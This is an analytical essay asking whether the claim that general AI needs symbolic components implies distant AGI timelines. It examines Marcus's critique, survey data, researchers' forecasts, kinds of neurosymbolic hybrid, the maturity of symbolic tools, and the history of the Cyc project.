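# Does a Need for Symbolic Components Mean That General AI Is Far Off?

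## What the neurosymbolic critique says and how it became a forecast

Artificial intelligence research has two old traditions. One builds neural networks, models whose behaviour comes from numerical weights adjusted on data. The other builds symbolic systems, which apply explicit rules to discrete symbols such as numbers, words or logical formulas. Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks trained to predict text, then usually trained further to follow instructions and to reason.

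The neurosymbolic critique is the claim that neural networks alone will not reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, or general AI), meaning AI that can do about the full range of human intellectual work, and that general AI also needs symbolic components such as a program interpreter, a planner, a logic solver or a proof checker. A hybrid, or neurosymbolic, system uses both neural networks and symbolic components. The critique's best-known advocate is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University. Many people who accept the critique conclude that general AI must be decades away.

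### What a network does and what a rule does

*Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018) introduces neural networks with a standard example, reading handwritten digits. Input units stand for the pixels of an image, and output units stand for the possible digits. Layers of "hidden" units connect the two, and each connection has a strength, or weight. The programmer shows the network a large set of images labeled with the correct digits. After each batch of images, an algorithm called back-propagation works out how much each connection contributed to the error, and the training procedure adjusts the weights a little to reduce it. The trained network reads new handwriting well, though no one has given it rules for telling the digits apart. An LLM learns by the same kind of adjustment on a far larger scale, but it takes in text instead of pixels and predicts the next fragment of text instead of a digit.

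*How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (Marcus, 2025) illustrates symbolic computation with the equation y = 3x + 2, where x and y are variables, placeholders that can take any number. The rule gives 11 when x is 3 and 3,000,002 when x is a million, and a machine can apply it without earlier experience of either number. *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) breaks this ability into four ingredients, which make up nearly all of ordinary software: variables, instances (the particular values), bindings that tie a variable to an instance, and operations that apply to every value in a class.

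A network faced with the same task would get sampled pairs, such as 1 with 5, 2 with 8 and 3 with 11, and would adjust its weights until its outputs fitted them. Its output for a million would then depend on the network and the samples. In 1997, Marcus ran a series of experiments that show how this can go wrong. He used an even simpler function, f(x) = x, whose output is the same as its input. He wrote the numbers in binary, with one unit per digit, and trained the networks on even numbers only. Marcus reports that they reproduced the even numbers they had seen and some they had not, but failed on all the odd ones; given 15, for example, a network output 14.

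Given fifteen, which is 1111 in binary, the network returned 1110. It had been trained only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, so the correct value for the last output unit was always 0. The last input unit was never switched on, so training could not adjust the connections leading out of it. A person who sees a few examples concludes that every digit should be copied, and copies the last one too. Adding hidden units and hidden layers to the network made no difference.

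These networks had three layers and were tiny by present standards, and Marcus grants in a footnote that success or failure depends heavily on how the experimenter encodes the problem. The experiment shows that a network can fit all its examples and generalise to similar ones without having acquired the rule that produced them. This is an important result, but it does not establish that every network, at any size and with any training, must fail in this way.

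Symbolic systems have the opposite trouble. Somebody has to supply the rules, and much of what people know is hard to put into rules. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* describes the longest attempt, Cyc, which the computer scientist Doug Lenat began in 1984. Its staff wrote down common sense in a logical language, with statements such as that a daughter is a child, that people love their children, and that seeing someone you love makes you smile. A program can then infer that seeing your daughter would make you smile. Cyc now holds more than 25 million such statements, but exceptions remain a problem, since not all people love their children. Perception is even harder to capture in rules. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) gives the example of a black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels, which has 2^256 possible states, about 1 followed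 by 77 zeros. Real cameras produce far larger images, which neural networks handle easily.

### What Marcus asks for

Marcus first set out the critique at book length in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). He has kept to its main demands since then and lists them again in his 2025 essay. He wants three things from the symbolic tradition.

Marcus wants AI to have operations over variables, such as y = 3x + 2. Part of his case comes from an experiment that he and his colleagues published in 1999. Seven-month-olds listened to syllables in the pattern ABB, such as "la ta ta", and then recognised the pattern in syllables they had not heard before. Marcus says they learned it in two minutes. The result is good evidence that people pick up abstract patterns early and from very little data. It is weaker evidence about machines, because it doesn't show what mechanism the infants use or whether another would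 work as well.

Marcus also wants structured representations. "Horse rides astronaut" and "astronaut rides horse" contain the same words but differ in who rides whom. A symbolic program can keep one slot for the rider and another for the mount, so the meaning of the phrase follows from its words and the slots they fill. The networks he criticised in 2018 received a sentence as a flat sequence of words and had to find substitutes for this structure, such as a word's position. He thought those substitutes were inadequate for telling "John promised Mary to leave" from "John promised to leave Mary".

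Finally, Marcus wants records that keep individuals separate from kinds. A company's database has a row for each customer, so a clerk can change one without affecting the others. A neural network stores what it has learned about one person and about people in general in the same weights. In his 2001 book, Marcus warned that such a system would over-generalise, and he now regards the hallucinations of LLMs, the false statements they produce in a confident tone, as that prediction come true. A related failure is losing track of particular things as their situation changes. Marcus gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, a text in which the speaker has left some clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet collected them. Asked where the clothes were, it continued "at my mom's house". The answer is a place, as it should be, but the wrong one. GPT-2 is long obsolete, so the example illustrates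 the complaint but is weak evidence for it.

"I don't think that we need to abandon deep learning," Marcus wrote in 2018, referring to work with many-layered neural networks. He compared it to a power screwdriver, useful in a toolbox that also holds hammers and pliers. He would keep it because, he argues, rules and variables alone don't explain learning, and learning from large amounts of data is what networks do best. In 2020, his examples of successful hybrids included Google Search and the Go-playing program AlphaGo. AlphaGo uses neural networks to estimate the worth of positions and a conventional search procedure to work through the possible moves.

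The strength of the claim varies between texts. In 2020 Marcus's goal was "robust" AI, a system that can apply what it knows as reliably and flexibly as an ordinary adult, which he called less ambitious than AGI. *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (Marcus, 2024) states that "There can be no path to AGI without neurosymbolic AI." Belle and Marcus are more careful, calling the neurosymbolic approach "likely necessary for progress" but insufficient on its own. The 2024 claim is the one for a forecaster to test, because it is the strongest and names general AI as the goal.

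Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has rejected even the hybrid version. According to Marcus, Hinton in 2015 likened the belief in symbols to the old belief that light needs an invisible "aether" to travel through, and in 2018 he compared a hybrid to adding electricity to a petrol engine when one could build an electric car. Hinton attributes the faults of networks to imperfect design and too little data and computing power, so he expects better and larger networks to overcome them.

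### From a claim about design to a claim about dates

In its shortest form the forecast reads: LLMs cannot be AGI, so AGI is far off. Bouchard (2025), in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, reasons in this way. The post argues that general intelligence requires fast and efficient learning, that current systems learn very slowly and inefficiently, and that making them larger will not change this. From there it concludes that AGI is "far away", with a chance of less than one in a thousand before the end of 2032. Bouchard's complaint is about the speed of learning, where Marcus's is about missing symbols, but the step from a defect in present systems to a distant date is the same. (Marcus too thinks that general AI is not close.)

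News coverage takes the step less openly. A March 2025 report in Fortune (2025) began with company leaders' expectations, including a remark by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that the milestone "could come as early as 2026". For the sceptical side, it cited Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who said that scaling up LLMs would not be enough for human-level AI, and a survey in which most researchers seemed to agree with him. The report thus set a survey about method against Amodei's remark about a date.

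Writers often cite that survey in arguments about timing. It comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, and appears in AAAI (2025), the report of a panel of 24 researchers on the future of the field. Of the 475 respondents, about 20% were students, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, and 19% worked in corporate research. 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

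A separate chapter, on reasoning, is closer to the neurosymbolic critique. In it, AAAI asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques human-level reasoning would require. The answers were as follows.

| Minimum symbolic share for human-level reasoning | Respondents to this question |
|---|---|
| 25% or below | 38.2% |
| At least 50% | 61.8% |
| At least 75% (included in the row above) | 24.8% |

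Only slightly more than 55% of the respondents, about 260 people, answered the reasoning questions, and 79% of those called the topic relevant to their own research. If all 260 answered this item, the 61.8% amounts to about 160 people, or a third of the whole sample. It is also unclear what half of a system means. It could be half of its code, half of its computing time or half of the credit for its answers, so respondents who gave the same answer may have meant different things.

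Popular accounts tend to conflate the two results. Scientific American, for instance, reports that AAAI asked its members whether neural networks alone would be enough and that the vast majority said no. But the 76% question was about "current AI approaches", not neural networks alone. By early 2025 those approaches already included LLMs that could write a short program and have an ordinary interpreter run it, so a respondent could doubt them without having any view on symbols. LeCun, for example, doubts that scaled-up LLMs will reach human-level AI, but he is also, as Marcus quotes him, "very skeptical" of neurosymbolic methods. The 76% is therefore good evidence that many researchers expected something new to be necessary, but it doesn't show how many of them thought it would be symbolic.

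AAAI did not ask when respondents expected AGI, how long the missing ingredient would take to find, or how many years a need for symbolic methods would add. A researcher who expected the missing ingredient within three years and one who expected it in fifty could both have ticked "very unlikely". The survey's other questions about AGI concerned priorities and policy. 77% of respondents put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of the direct pursuit of AGI, and RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* mentions a question about halting AGI research until people have methods to control such systems fully.

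The counter-argument to the forecast is that the critique could be entirely right without implying a long wait. Symbol manipulation, search (trying many candidate steps and keeping those that meet a goal) and formal verifiers (programs that check mechanically whether a proof or a program meets an exact specification) are old and well understood. The Logic Theorist proved theorems by symbolic means in 1956, and engineers now routinely use its distant descendants to check the correctness of computer hardware and software. Marcus himself stresses that operations over variables underlie virtually all the world's software. On this argument, if general AI turns out to need such parts, a laboratory can connect existing ones to its networks instead of inventing them, as developers did when they gave LLMs a Python interpreter, a step that Marcus counts as vindication. The AAAI panel's report supports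 the claim that these methods are old and widely used, but it lists how best to integrate LLMs with symbolic reasoning among the open questions for research.

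## Finding the missing premise and the kind of hybrid it assumes

Some people who accept the critique that neural networks need symbolic components forecast that general AI is decades away. Others who accept it reply that a laboratory can simply connect existing symbolic tools to its networks. The two groups disagree about how long it will take to combine them.

### The inference written out

In full, the inference has five lines:

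1. Neural networks alone will not reach general AI.
2. General AI needs a hybrid system.
3. Nobody has yet built the kind of hybrid it needs.
4. Building that hybrid will take decades.
5. General AI is therefore decades away.

The critique consists of the first two lines. They cover only what general AI must contain, so no date follows from them. Similarly, we can't work out when a house will be finished just from knowing that it needs a roof. The conclusion depends on the claim that the hybrid will take decades, which needs its own evidence.

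A forecaster who adds years because of the critique must also assume that the hybrid will be ready later than everything else general AI requires. If the hybrid takes until 2035 and some unrelated obstacle takes until 2040 to overcome, general AI arrives in 2040 whether or not it needs symbols.

Past neglect of symbolic methods is a poor reason to expect general AI to take decades more. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus complains that nearly all funding has gone into making networks larger, and he thinks Hinton's hostility to symbols probably delayed useful tools by years. He may be right, but a delay caused by neglect ends when companies change their minds, and Marcus also suspects that OpenAI, Anthropic and others already do more neurosymbolic work than they make public.

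The other possible argument is that the hybrid is hard to build however much money goes into it. That depends on the kind of hybrid. Under a broad definition, one already exists. Marcus quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says that an LLM with a code interpreter is "obviously" neurosymbolic. If nobody has built the necessary hybrid, it must be a more demanding kind.

### Hybrid advocates who expect general AI soon

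If the critique implied a distant date, the people who hold it most firmly should all give distant dates. Several of them don't.

Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests of how well a system copes with unfamiliar puzzles, holds a version of the critique. According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he thinks the era of reaching intelligence simply by scaling up models is over, and that the field is moving toward systems that work out solutions to new problems much as human programmers do. Yet in August 2025 he said that his estimate for AGI had fallen from about ten years to about five, and in March 2026 he spoke of the early 2030s. He moved the forecast earlier again in September 2026, after OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra did well on the newest of his tests. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports him saying that progress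 was "twice as fast" as he had foreseen, but doesn't give a new year. His standard for AGI is demanding. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the organisation behind the tests, defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist who helped popularise the term AGI, expects it even sooner. His Hyperon project combines neural networks with logical reasoning and evolutionary learning, a method that varies candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. In *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI*, Goertzel (2026) writes that continued scaling of current LLMs probably won't produce human-level general intelligence, but his best guess for the breakthrough is still 2027 or 2028. Al-Sibai, in *Artificial Superintelligence Could Arrive by 2027, Scientist Predicts*, reports that he had earlier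 considered 2029 or 2030 most likely and 2027 possible.

Peter Voss, who runs a small AI company, criticizes LLMs more strongly than Marcus does and gives a shorter timeline than Chollet. In *The Secret is Out*, he argues that LLMs cannot achieve AGI at all, because they cannot take in and check new knowledge as they go. He wants a "fully integrated neuro-symbolic architecture". He reports that his team of twelve has trained a system to roughly the language and reasoning of a three- or four-year-old. He expects that, with about 50 more people, the team could bring it to the level of an educated adult who works remotely within 18 to 24 months.

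These forecasts are weak evidence about the date. Goertzel and Voss both lead projects that would benefit if people believed them, and Voss's post ends with an appeal for a strategic partner. Voss (2006) said that no fundamental technology remained to be invented, that AGI would arrive in less than ten years, and that his own company projected three to six. Those dates have all passed. In his recent post, he again sees no fundamental theoretical or technical obstacle, only a shortage of staff. His record is relevant to any forecaster who thinks that the symbolic parts are ready and only need connecting, since Voss thought roughly the same twenty years ago.

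But the forecasts are good evidence against inferring that general AI is far off from its need for symbolic components. Chollet, Goertzel and Voss all think that something beyond larger networks is necessary, yet they give early dates without contradicting themselves. Conversely, Bouchard expects general AI to be far away for a reason unrelated to symbols.

Marcus is more cautious than any of the three and may well expect a long wait, but his bets don't commit him to one lasting decades. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (June 2022), Marcus mentioned that he had offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AGI would not exist by 2029. Musk didn't reply. Someone who expects general AI in 2031 could offer the same bet. At the end of 2024, Marcus made another bet, with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, on ten difficult tasks. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), Marcus wrote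 that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded on any of them.

The dates are also not strictly comparable, because people use different standards for AGI. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI "has arrived", and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, speaking for himself, said, "I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. ARC Prize, which ran the tests that GPT-6 Astra did so well on, does not claim that the model is AGI.

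### What Marcus and Alexander disagreed about in 2022

Marcus mentioned the Musk bet in a post that was part of an exchange with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger. The exchange is a rare case in which both sides put numbers on the critique. Alexander had argued on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that the failures of GPT-2 and GPT-3 did not show that larger networks would fail too. He ended with a list of predictions, three of them about whatever system most people eventually agree is AGI.

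| Alexander's prediction about the first AGI | His probability |
|---|---|
| It will descend in some important way from the deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% |
| It will do so, and will involve no further paradigm shift centred on people deliberately adding neurosymbolic systems | 66% |
| It will do so, and will involve no further paradigm shift of any kind, apart from basics such as sensors and longer inputs | 40% |

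Marcus answered that he put 90% on the need for a paradigm shift, compared with the 60% he attributed to Alexander. He put 80% on the need for symbol manipulation "as part of the mix", which he called more than double Alexander's 34%. He evidently got the 60% and 34% by subtracting Alexander's 40% and 66% from 100%.

The subtraction isn't quite right for symbols. Alexander's 66% is the probability that AGI descends from deep learning *and* has no added neurosymbolic part. The remaining 34% covers two cases. In the first, AGI descends from deep learning and does have such a part, which has a probability of 90 − 66 = 24%. In the second, which has the other 10%, AGI doesn't descend from deep learning, and Alexander did not say how likely such a system would be to use symbols. His probability for added symbols is therefore between 24%, if it never would, and 34%, if it always would. Marcus used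 the top of that range. His 60% for a paradigm shift is sound, because an AGI with no roots in deep learning would itself be a paradigm shift. The correction makes the gap between the two men slightly wider than Marcus thought.

Their wording differs as well. Alexander asked whether people would deliberately add symbolic systems, so a network that learned to manipulate symbols by itself would count for his side. Marcus thought "descend" was ambiguous. If the first AGI were half LLM and half something like Cyc, he wrote, champions of deep learning could declare victory and he could declare a moral victory for neurosymbolic AI.

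These numbers have no dates, which is the most important thing about them for a forecaster. Alexander dated two other predictions, about better language models before 2030, but his predictions on AGI begin "When we finally get something that most people agree is AGI". Marcus described some of his own predictions as "tied not to time but to architecture". The exchange gives two views of how likely AGI is to involve symbols, but it doesn't address how long adding them would take.

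Marcus used "paradigm shift" to mean something more ordinary than the scientific revolution, and the long wait, that the phrase suggests. He would count it as a paradigm shift if the field stopped merely enlarging LLMs and made them one component of a larger system, for example one with a memory that stores symbolic statements and can read them back. He wrote that he would feel "particularly vindicated" by a turn toward systems such as MRKL, AI21's design for connecting a language model to outside modules such as calculators and databases. OpenAI began to connect LLMs to a Python interpreter in 2023, about a year later, so a change of the general kind he had in mind reached a commercial product quickly. However, an interpreter is not the symbolic memory that Marcus described, and he had never said that such a connection would be enough for AGI.

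### Five depths of hybrid

Henry Kautz, a computer scientist, sorted hybrids into six classes in a 2020 lecture, *The Third AI Summer*. His notation shows which part controls the process. In Symbolic[Neuro], a symbolic program runs the process and calls a network as a subroutine, and in Neuro[Symbolic], a network has a symbolic reasoning engine inside it. In Neuro | Symbolic, the two parts pass work back and forth. Two other classes use symbolic rules in training, either to produce the examples a network learns from or to shape the network itself. The last class is a network that takes in symbols and outputs symbols, which makes an ordinary language model a trivial hybrid.

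Kautz's classes describe how the neural and symbolic parts are arranged, but depth, meaning how much the network itself must change to work with the symbolic part, matters more for estimating when general AI will arrive. A small task shows the difference. A school has to fit four exams (art, biology, chemistry and drama) into a morning and an afternoon session. Some pupils take both art and biology, some biology and chemistry, and some chemistry and drama, so the exams in each of those pairs must be in different sessions. Of the 2^4 = 16 possible timetables, two work: art and chemistry in the morning with biology and drama in the afternoon, or the reverse.

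**An LLM calls Python.** Along with the school's request, the LLM receives a description of the tools it may use and the format for requesting one. It first writes a tool call, which is a request that names the Python tool and contains a short program to go through the sixteen timetables and print those without a clash. The scaffold, the ordinary software around the model, recognises the format, runs the program and adds the printed result to the model's input. The LLM reads the result and writes its reply to the school. The Python interpreter is the ordinary one that programmers use, and the call doesn't change the network's weights. Developers do train LLMs to use tools well, but the LLM and the interpreter exchange only text.

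The LLM decides whether to call Python and what program to write. If it leaves out the clash between chemistry and drama, Python will correctly solve the wrong problem. The literal meaning of Kautz's Neuro[Symbolic] covers a network that calls Python, but he meant a much closer union, with the reasoning inside the network.

**A network proposes and a verifier rejects.** The network writes a complete timetable, and a checking program compares it with the list of clashing pairs. If the network puts both art and biology in the morning, the program rejects the timetable and reports the clash, and the network tries again. The check runs on every proposal, whether or not the network asks for it, so no timetable with a listed clash gets through. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof does this in mathematics. Belle and Marcus describe it as a language model feeding a search through formal proofs, which are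 verified by Lean, a symbolic proof assistant.

**A network guides a symbolic search.** Here the symbolic program controls the search, as in Symbolic[Neuro]. It places one exam at a time, checks for clashes and backs up when it gets stuck, while a network trained on earlier timetables suggests which exam and session to try next. The suggestions are useless when there are only sixteen possible timetables, because the program can easily try them all, but forty exams in ten sessions have 10^40 possible timetables, far too many to try one by one. Bad suggestions slow the search but cannot make it accept a clash. AlphaGo divides the work in a similar way, but no search can play out every game of Go to the end, so its strength depends heavily on how good the networks' estimates are.

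**Training includes the rule.** The developer can also write the rule against clashes into the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. Suppose that the network gives each exam a probability of being in the morning. One method, called semantic loss, works out the probability that sessions drawn at random from those figures would obey the rule, and takes the negative logarithm of it as a penalty:

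penalty = −ln P(the timetable obeys the rule)

An untrained network that gives every exam a probability of 0.5 has a 2 in 16 chance of producing a valid timetable, so the penalty is −ln(0.125), or about 2.08. If training moves art and chemistry to 0.9 and biology and drama to 0.1, the chance of a valid timetable rises to 0.9^4 + 0.1^4, or about 0.656, and the penalty falls to 0.42. The rule has shaped the weights, and the network no longer needs an outside program to draw up a timetable.

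The trained network doesn't guarantee a timetable without clashes. If someone drew the sessions at random from its probabilities, about a third of the timetables would still contain a clash. Choosing the likelier session for each exam would remove the clashes in this tiny case, but isn't guaranteed to do so in larger ones. Belle and Marcus warn that networks may break such rules after training, and that they sometimes learn properties the developer didn't intend.

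**The network reasons symbolically internally.** At the deepest level, the network would hold something like a variable for each exam, bind it to a session, and apply the rule "these two must differ" to any pair of exams in any school, including subjects it had never encountered. It would do this without an outside program or a list of rules that a developer adds to the training for each new task. Marcus's small networks lacked this ability in 1997. Kautz presented symbolic reasoning inside a neural engine as a research aim.

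Depth affects the date because some of the best-known objections to hybrids apply mainly to the deeper kinds. Scientific American reports that LeCun calls neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with neural-network learning. The usual reason for such a view is that back-propagation must calculate how a tiny change in each weight would change the error, but a symbolic step outputs a yes or a no, which a tiny change usually doesn't alter. Semantic loss gets around this by replacing yes and no with probabilities. A tool call avoids the problem because training doesn't have to send an error signal back through the Python interpreter. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, has a different objection, that adding a "more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". His objection applies most to rules that experts write into training by hand and least to a program that the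 LLM writes for itself.

### How deep a hybrid each author asks for

Voss's requirements are the most demanding. In his design, perception, language and symbolic reasoning all share one representation of knowledge, and the system learns without back-propagation and includes no existing LLM. Goertzel thinks that grounding a language model in symbolic reasoning tools, a fairly shallow arrangement, is enough to make AI reliable on business data, but for AGI he is building Hyperon. Chollet seems content with something in between, in which a system searches for a program that solves a given problem and neural networks help guide the search.

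Marcus is the hardest to place. In his July 2025 essay, he celebrates LLMs that call Python but adds that this may not get anyone to AGI. Crediting Voss, he writes that "we need far more integration than a mere bolt-on would provide", and that leaving LLMs at the core of future systems may be a mistake. So he rejects the shallowest hybrid as a route to AGI, but he doesn't say which of the deeper ones would work. He writes that there are many ways to combine symbols and networks, and that he is "not at all convinced we have the right one." The hybrids he praises most, such as AlphaGo and AlphaProof, are in the middle of the range.

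His paper with Belle seems to set a less demanding requirement. Belle and Marcus suggest that a logical solver "distinct from the LLM machinery is unavoidable", which describes a separate part rather than a network with symbols inside. They also call for "more robust integration" between the parts, since tests of LLMs with tools had given mixed results. In a footnote, they leave open whether a Python interpreter counts as neurosymbolic in the same sense as a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. The two works are compatible if a separate solver can be part of a closely integrated system, but Marcus doesn't specify in either one exactly how much integration he considers enough.

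The argument that a laboratory can quickly add the missing parts therefore answers Marcus only if shallow hybrids suffice. If he is right that they don't, the short time it took to connect a Python interpreter is little evidence of how long the necessary hybrid will take. But this doesn't show that general AI is far off, because "more than a bolt-on" could mean a verifier and a search procedure, which DeepMind has already joined to networks, or an architecture that nobody has yet designed, and these would take very different amounts of time to build.

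Marcus thinks AI lacks more than symbols. The 2025 essay lists other gaps, including unreliable reasoning, poor spatial reasoning, and the problem of tying symbols to the things they stand for. If some of these gaps would take just as long to close in any design, they may account for much of the wait he expects. A forecaster who attributes the whole wait to the missing symbols would then overestimate the delay they cause.

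His case against shallow hybrids rested partly on how they performed in 2025. "Code agents", he wrote, "inevitably fall apart" on more complex tasks that require reasoning, because the LLM that writes the code depends on similarity to its training examples. That claim now looks too strong. In September 2026 ARC Prize described how GPT-6 Astra, given a place to run code, played games whose rules it had to discover. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find its way, then added one for combat, another to model moving patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. It was making many tool calls like the one in the exam example, and this worked on games that were new to it. This doesn't prove that shallow hybrids suffice for general AI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most human work lacks.

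In a version of the test where it could keep notes but not run code, Astra also invented a compact shorthand for each game, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of moves. This fits none of the five depths neatly, because the notes are symbolic but the same network writes and reads them, with no outside program to apply the rules. In July 2025 Marcus listed the ability to build symbolic models of the world on the fly among the things AI still lacked. Fourteen months later he called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds and manipulates such models. He added that nobody yet knew how robust the ability was, and that he expected many failures on open-ended real-world tasks.

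## Checking whether the symbolic parts are ready to use

Anyone who expects a hybrid soon relies on the claim that symbolic components are old, well understood and ready to connect. The table shows whether that claim holds for six of them. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a SAT solver that also handles arithmetic and data structures. Lean is the proof checker that AlphaProof uses.

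| Component | What goes in | What it guarantees | When it matured | What it handles today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program interpreter | A program and its data | It carries out the instructions as the language defines them | Lisp around 1960, Python from 1991 | Programs of millions of lines |
| Heuristic search, such as the A* algorithm | A start, the allowed moves, a goal and an estimate of the distance left | A* finds the cheapest route, provided the estimate is never too high | A* in 1968 | With some preparation, road maps with about 20 million junctions |
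| SAT solver | A formula with true-or-false variables | Values that satisfy the formula, or a correct report that none exist, if it finishes | Basic method in 1962, large gains around 2000 | Many industrial formulas with millions of variables, though some with a few hundred defeat it |
| SMT solver | The same, plus arithmetic and data structures | The same, but it may answer "unknown" | The 2000s | Routine checks of software; Amazon's cloud division ran about a billion queries a day by 2022 |
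| Classical planner | The starting facts, a goal, and actions with their conditions and effects | A sequence of actions that reaches the goal, if the description is accurate | STRIPS in 1971, a shared input language in 1998 | Plans of hundreds of steps in favourable domains |
| Proof checker, such as Lean | A statement and a proof in a formal language | Every step follows from the axioms | First checkers in the late 1960s, Lean in 2013 | A shared library of well over a million lines of mathematics |

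A SAT solver would treat the four-exam timetable as four true-or-false variables, one per exam, with "true" meaning the morning, and three conditions, each requiring two of the variables to differ. It would return one of the two valid timetables. Suppose a pupil now signs up for both art and chemistry. Art, biology and chemistry then all clash with one another, so they can't fit into two sessions, and the solver would report that no valid timetable exists. Lean could check a general proof that three mutually clashing exams never fit into two sessions.

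This generality is much of what advocates want from symbols. *Neurosymbolic AI* (d'Avila Garcez, 2025) gives the example of a rule for ordering any number of objects: if A is greater than B, and B is greater than C, then A is greater than C.

The guarantees cover only the step from input to answer, so none of these tools would detect a clash that the school forgot to list. Similarly, a Lean proof can be valid but prove a slightly different statement from the one the mathematician intended.

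Symbolic tools also aren't guaranteed to produce an answer in a reasonable time. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will ever finish. A SAT solver always finishes in principle, but in the worst case its running time can double with each extra variable. Solvers can handle the huge formulas that come from chip designs because the regular structure of those formulas lets a solver rule out vast numbers of combinations at once. A general AI couldn't count on every problem having such a structure.

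### How quickly a search grows

It is easy to calculate how long a search takes in program synthesis, the automatic search for a program that fits given examples or a specification. Suppose a language has 100 operations and a program is a sequence of them. Then there are 100^5, or 10^10, programs of length five and 100^10, or 10^20, of length ten. The times below are for a computer that tests a million programs a second.

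| Choices at each step | Length of program | Number of programs | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 10^10 | 2.8 hours |
| 100 | 10 | 10^20 | 3.2 million years |
| 5 | 10 | about 10 million | 10 seconds |
| 5 | 20 | about 10^14 | 3 years |

Faster hardware barely helps, because a computer a thousand times as fast could only search for programs one and a half steps longer in the same time. But if a neural network picks the five most promising operations at each step, the search for a ten-step program takes ten seconds instead of millions of years. AlphaGo's networks narrowed the choice of moves in this way in Go, whose game tree contains about 10^170 positions, according to Scientific American.

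Narrowing the search to five operations per step works only if the right one is always among them. If the network includes it 95% of the time at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of keeping the correct ten-step program is 0.95^10, or about 60%. At 80% per step, the chance falls to about 11%. The search algorithm may be half a century old, but its usefulness on a hard problem depends on how good the network is. Even if the network always includes the right operation, five choices per step still produce too many programs to search once the programs are long enough, as the last row of the table shows.

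The calculation also assumes that the computer can tell when it has found the right program. This is easy to check for a program that sorts a list, but much harder for one that decides which customer complaints deserve an apology, because somebody first has to write rules for which complaints deserve one.

### Forty years of writing down common sense

Doug Lenat's Cyc project tried to supply such knowledge by hand. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued that large programs had always taken enormous labour to build and had broken down in situations their builders had not foreseen. When specialist knowledge fails, a person can fall back on general knowledge and on analogies with other fields. The expert systems of the day, programs that held specialists' rules for one field, could not. The team planned to spend a decade building a knowledge base that programs could fall back on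 in this way.

*Evaluating CYC* (Davis, 2016) reports that the project first set out to encode 400 sample articles from a desk encyclopedia, together with everything a reader must already know to understand them. Lenat expected the work to speed up later. According to an abstract quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), he predicted that once Cyc contained enough knowledge, it would learn by reading and then by running its own scientific experiments. *Cyc*, a report on the project's first five years, gave the target size of the knowledge base as around 100 million axioms.

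Lenat (1995) gives examples of what the staff had entered by then. One is that you have to be awake to eat. Another is that if you cut a lump of peanut butter in half, each half is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table. People rarely write such things down, even for children, so the staff could not copy them out of books.

They looked instead for places where a writer had relied on the reader's common sense. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes a sentence in which someone leads a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet". A reader knows that "its" refers to the horse, because horses have heads and barns don't. A staff member would write this down, generalise it to "animals have heads", and then add that an animal normally has only one head, keeps it for life and doesn't share it with another animal.

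Cyc's staff saved a great deal of work by generalising. They would have needed about 100 million rules to state separately that a moose isn't a mouse, and so on for every pair among the 10,000 most common types of living thing. Instead, they gave Cyc the biologists' classification of species and one rule, that two groups don't overlap unless one is part of the other.

Even so, Cyc's tens of millions of assertions took about 2,000 person-years. Liu's *Cyc*, an essay summarizing the project's history, puts the totals at 30 million rules and $200 million. That comes to only about $7 per rule and, at 1,800 working hours a year, seven minutes of work, but Cyc needed a great many rules. At the same rate, the 70 million still missing from the early target would take another 4,700 person-years, or more than ninety years for a staff of fifty. Cycorp, the company that Lenat founded to develop Cyc,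 couldn't simply hire more people to speed this up. Lenat and Marcus report that larger teams generally got less done in total, because their work became less coherent and they had longer chains of management.

This estimate is rough because the early target was a guess and the number of rules is a poor measure of how much Cyc knows, since one good rule can replace millions of narrow ones.

### What Cyc achieved

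Cyc has had paying customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital, to help find suitable patients for clinical studies. The general knowledge base was not enough, so the developers also had to add new information and build an interface for doctors' questions. Cycorp still markets Cyc for hospital operations and supply chains.

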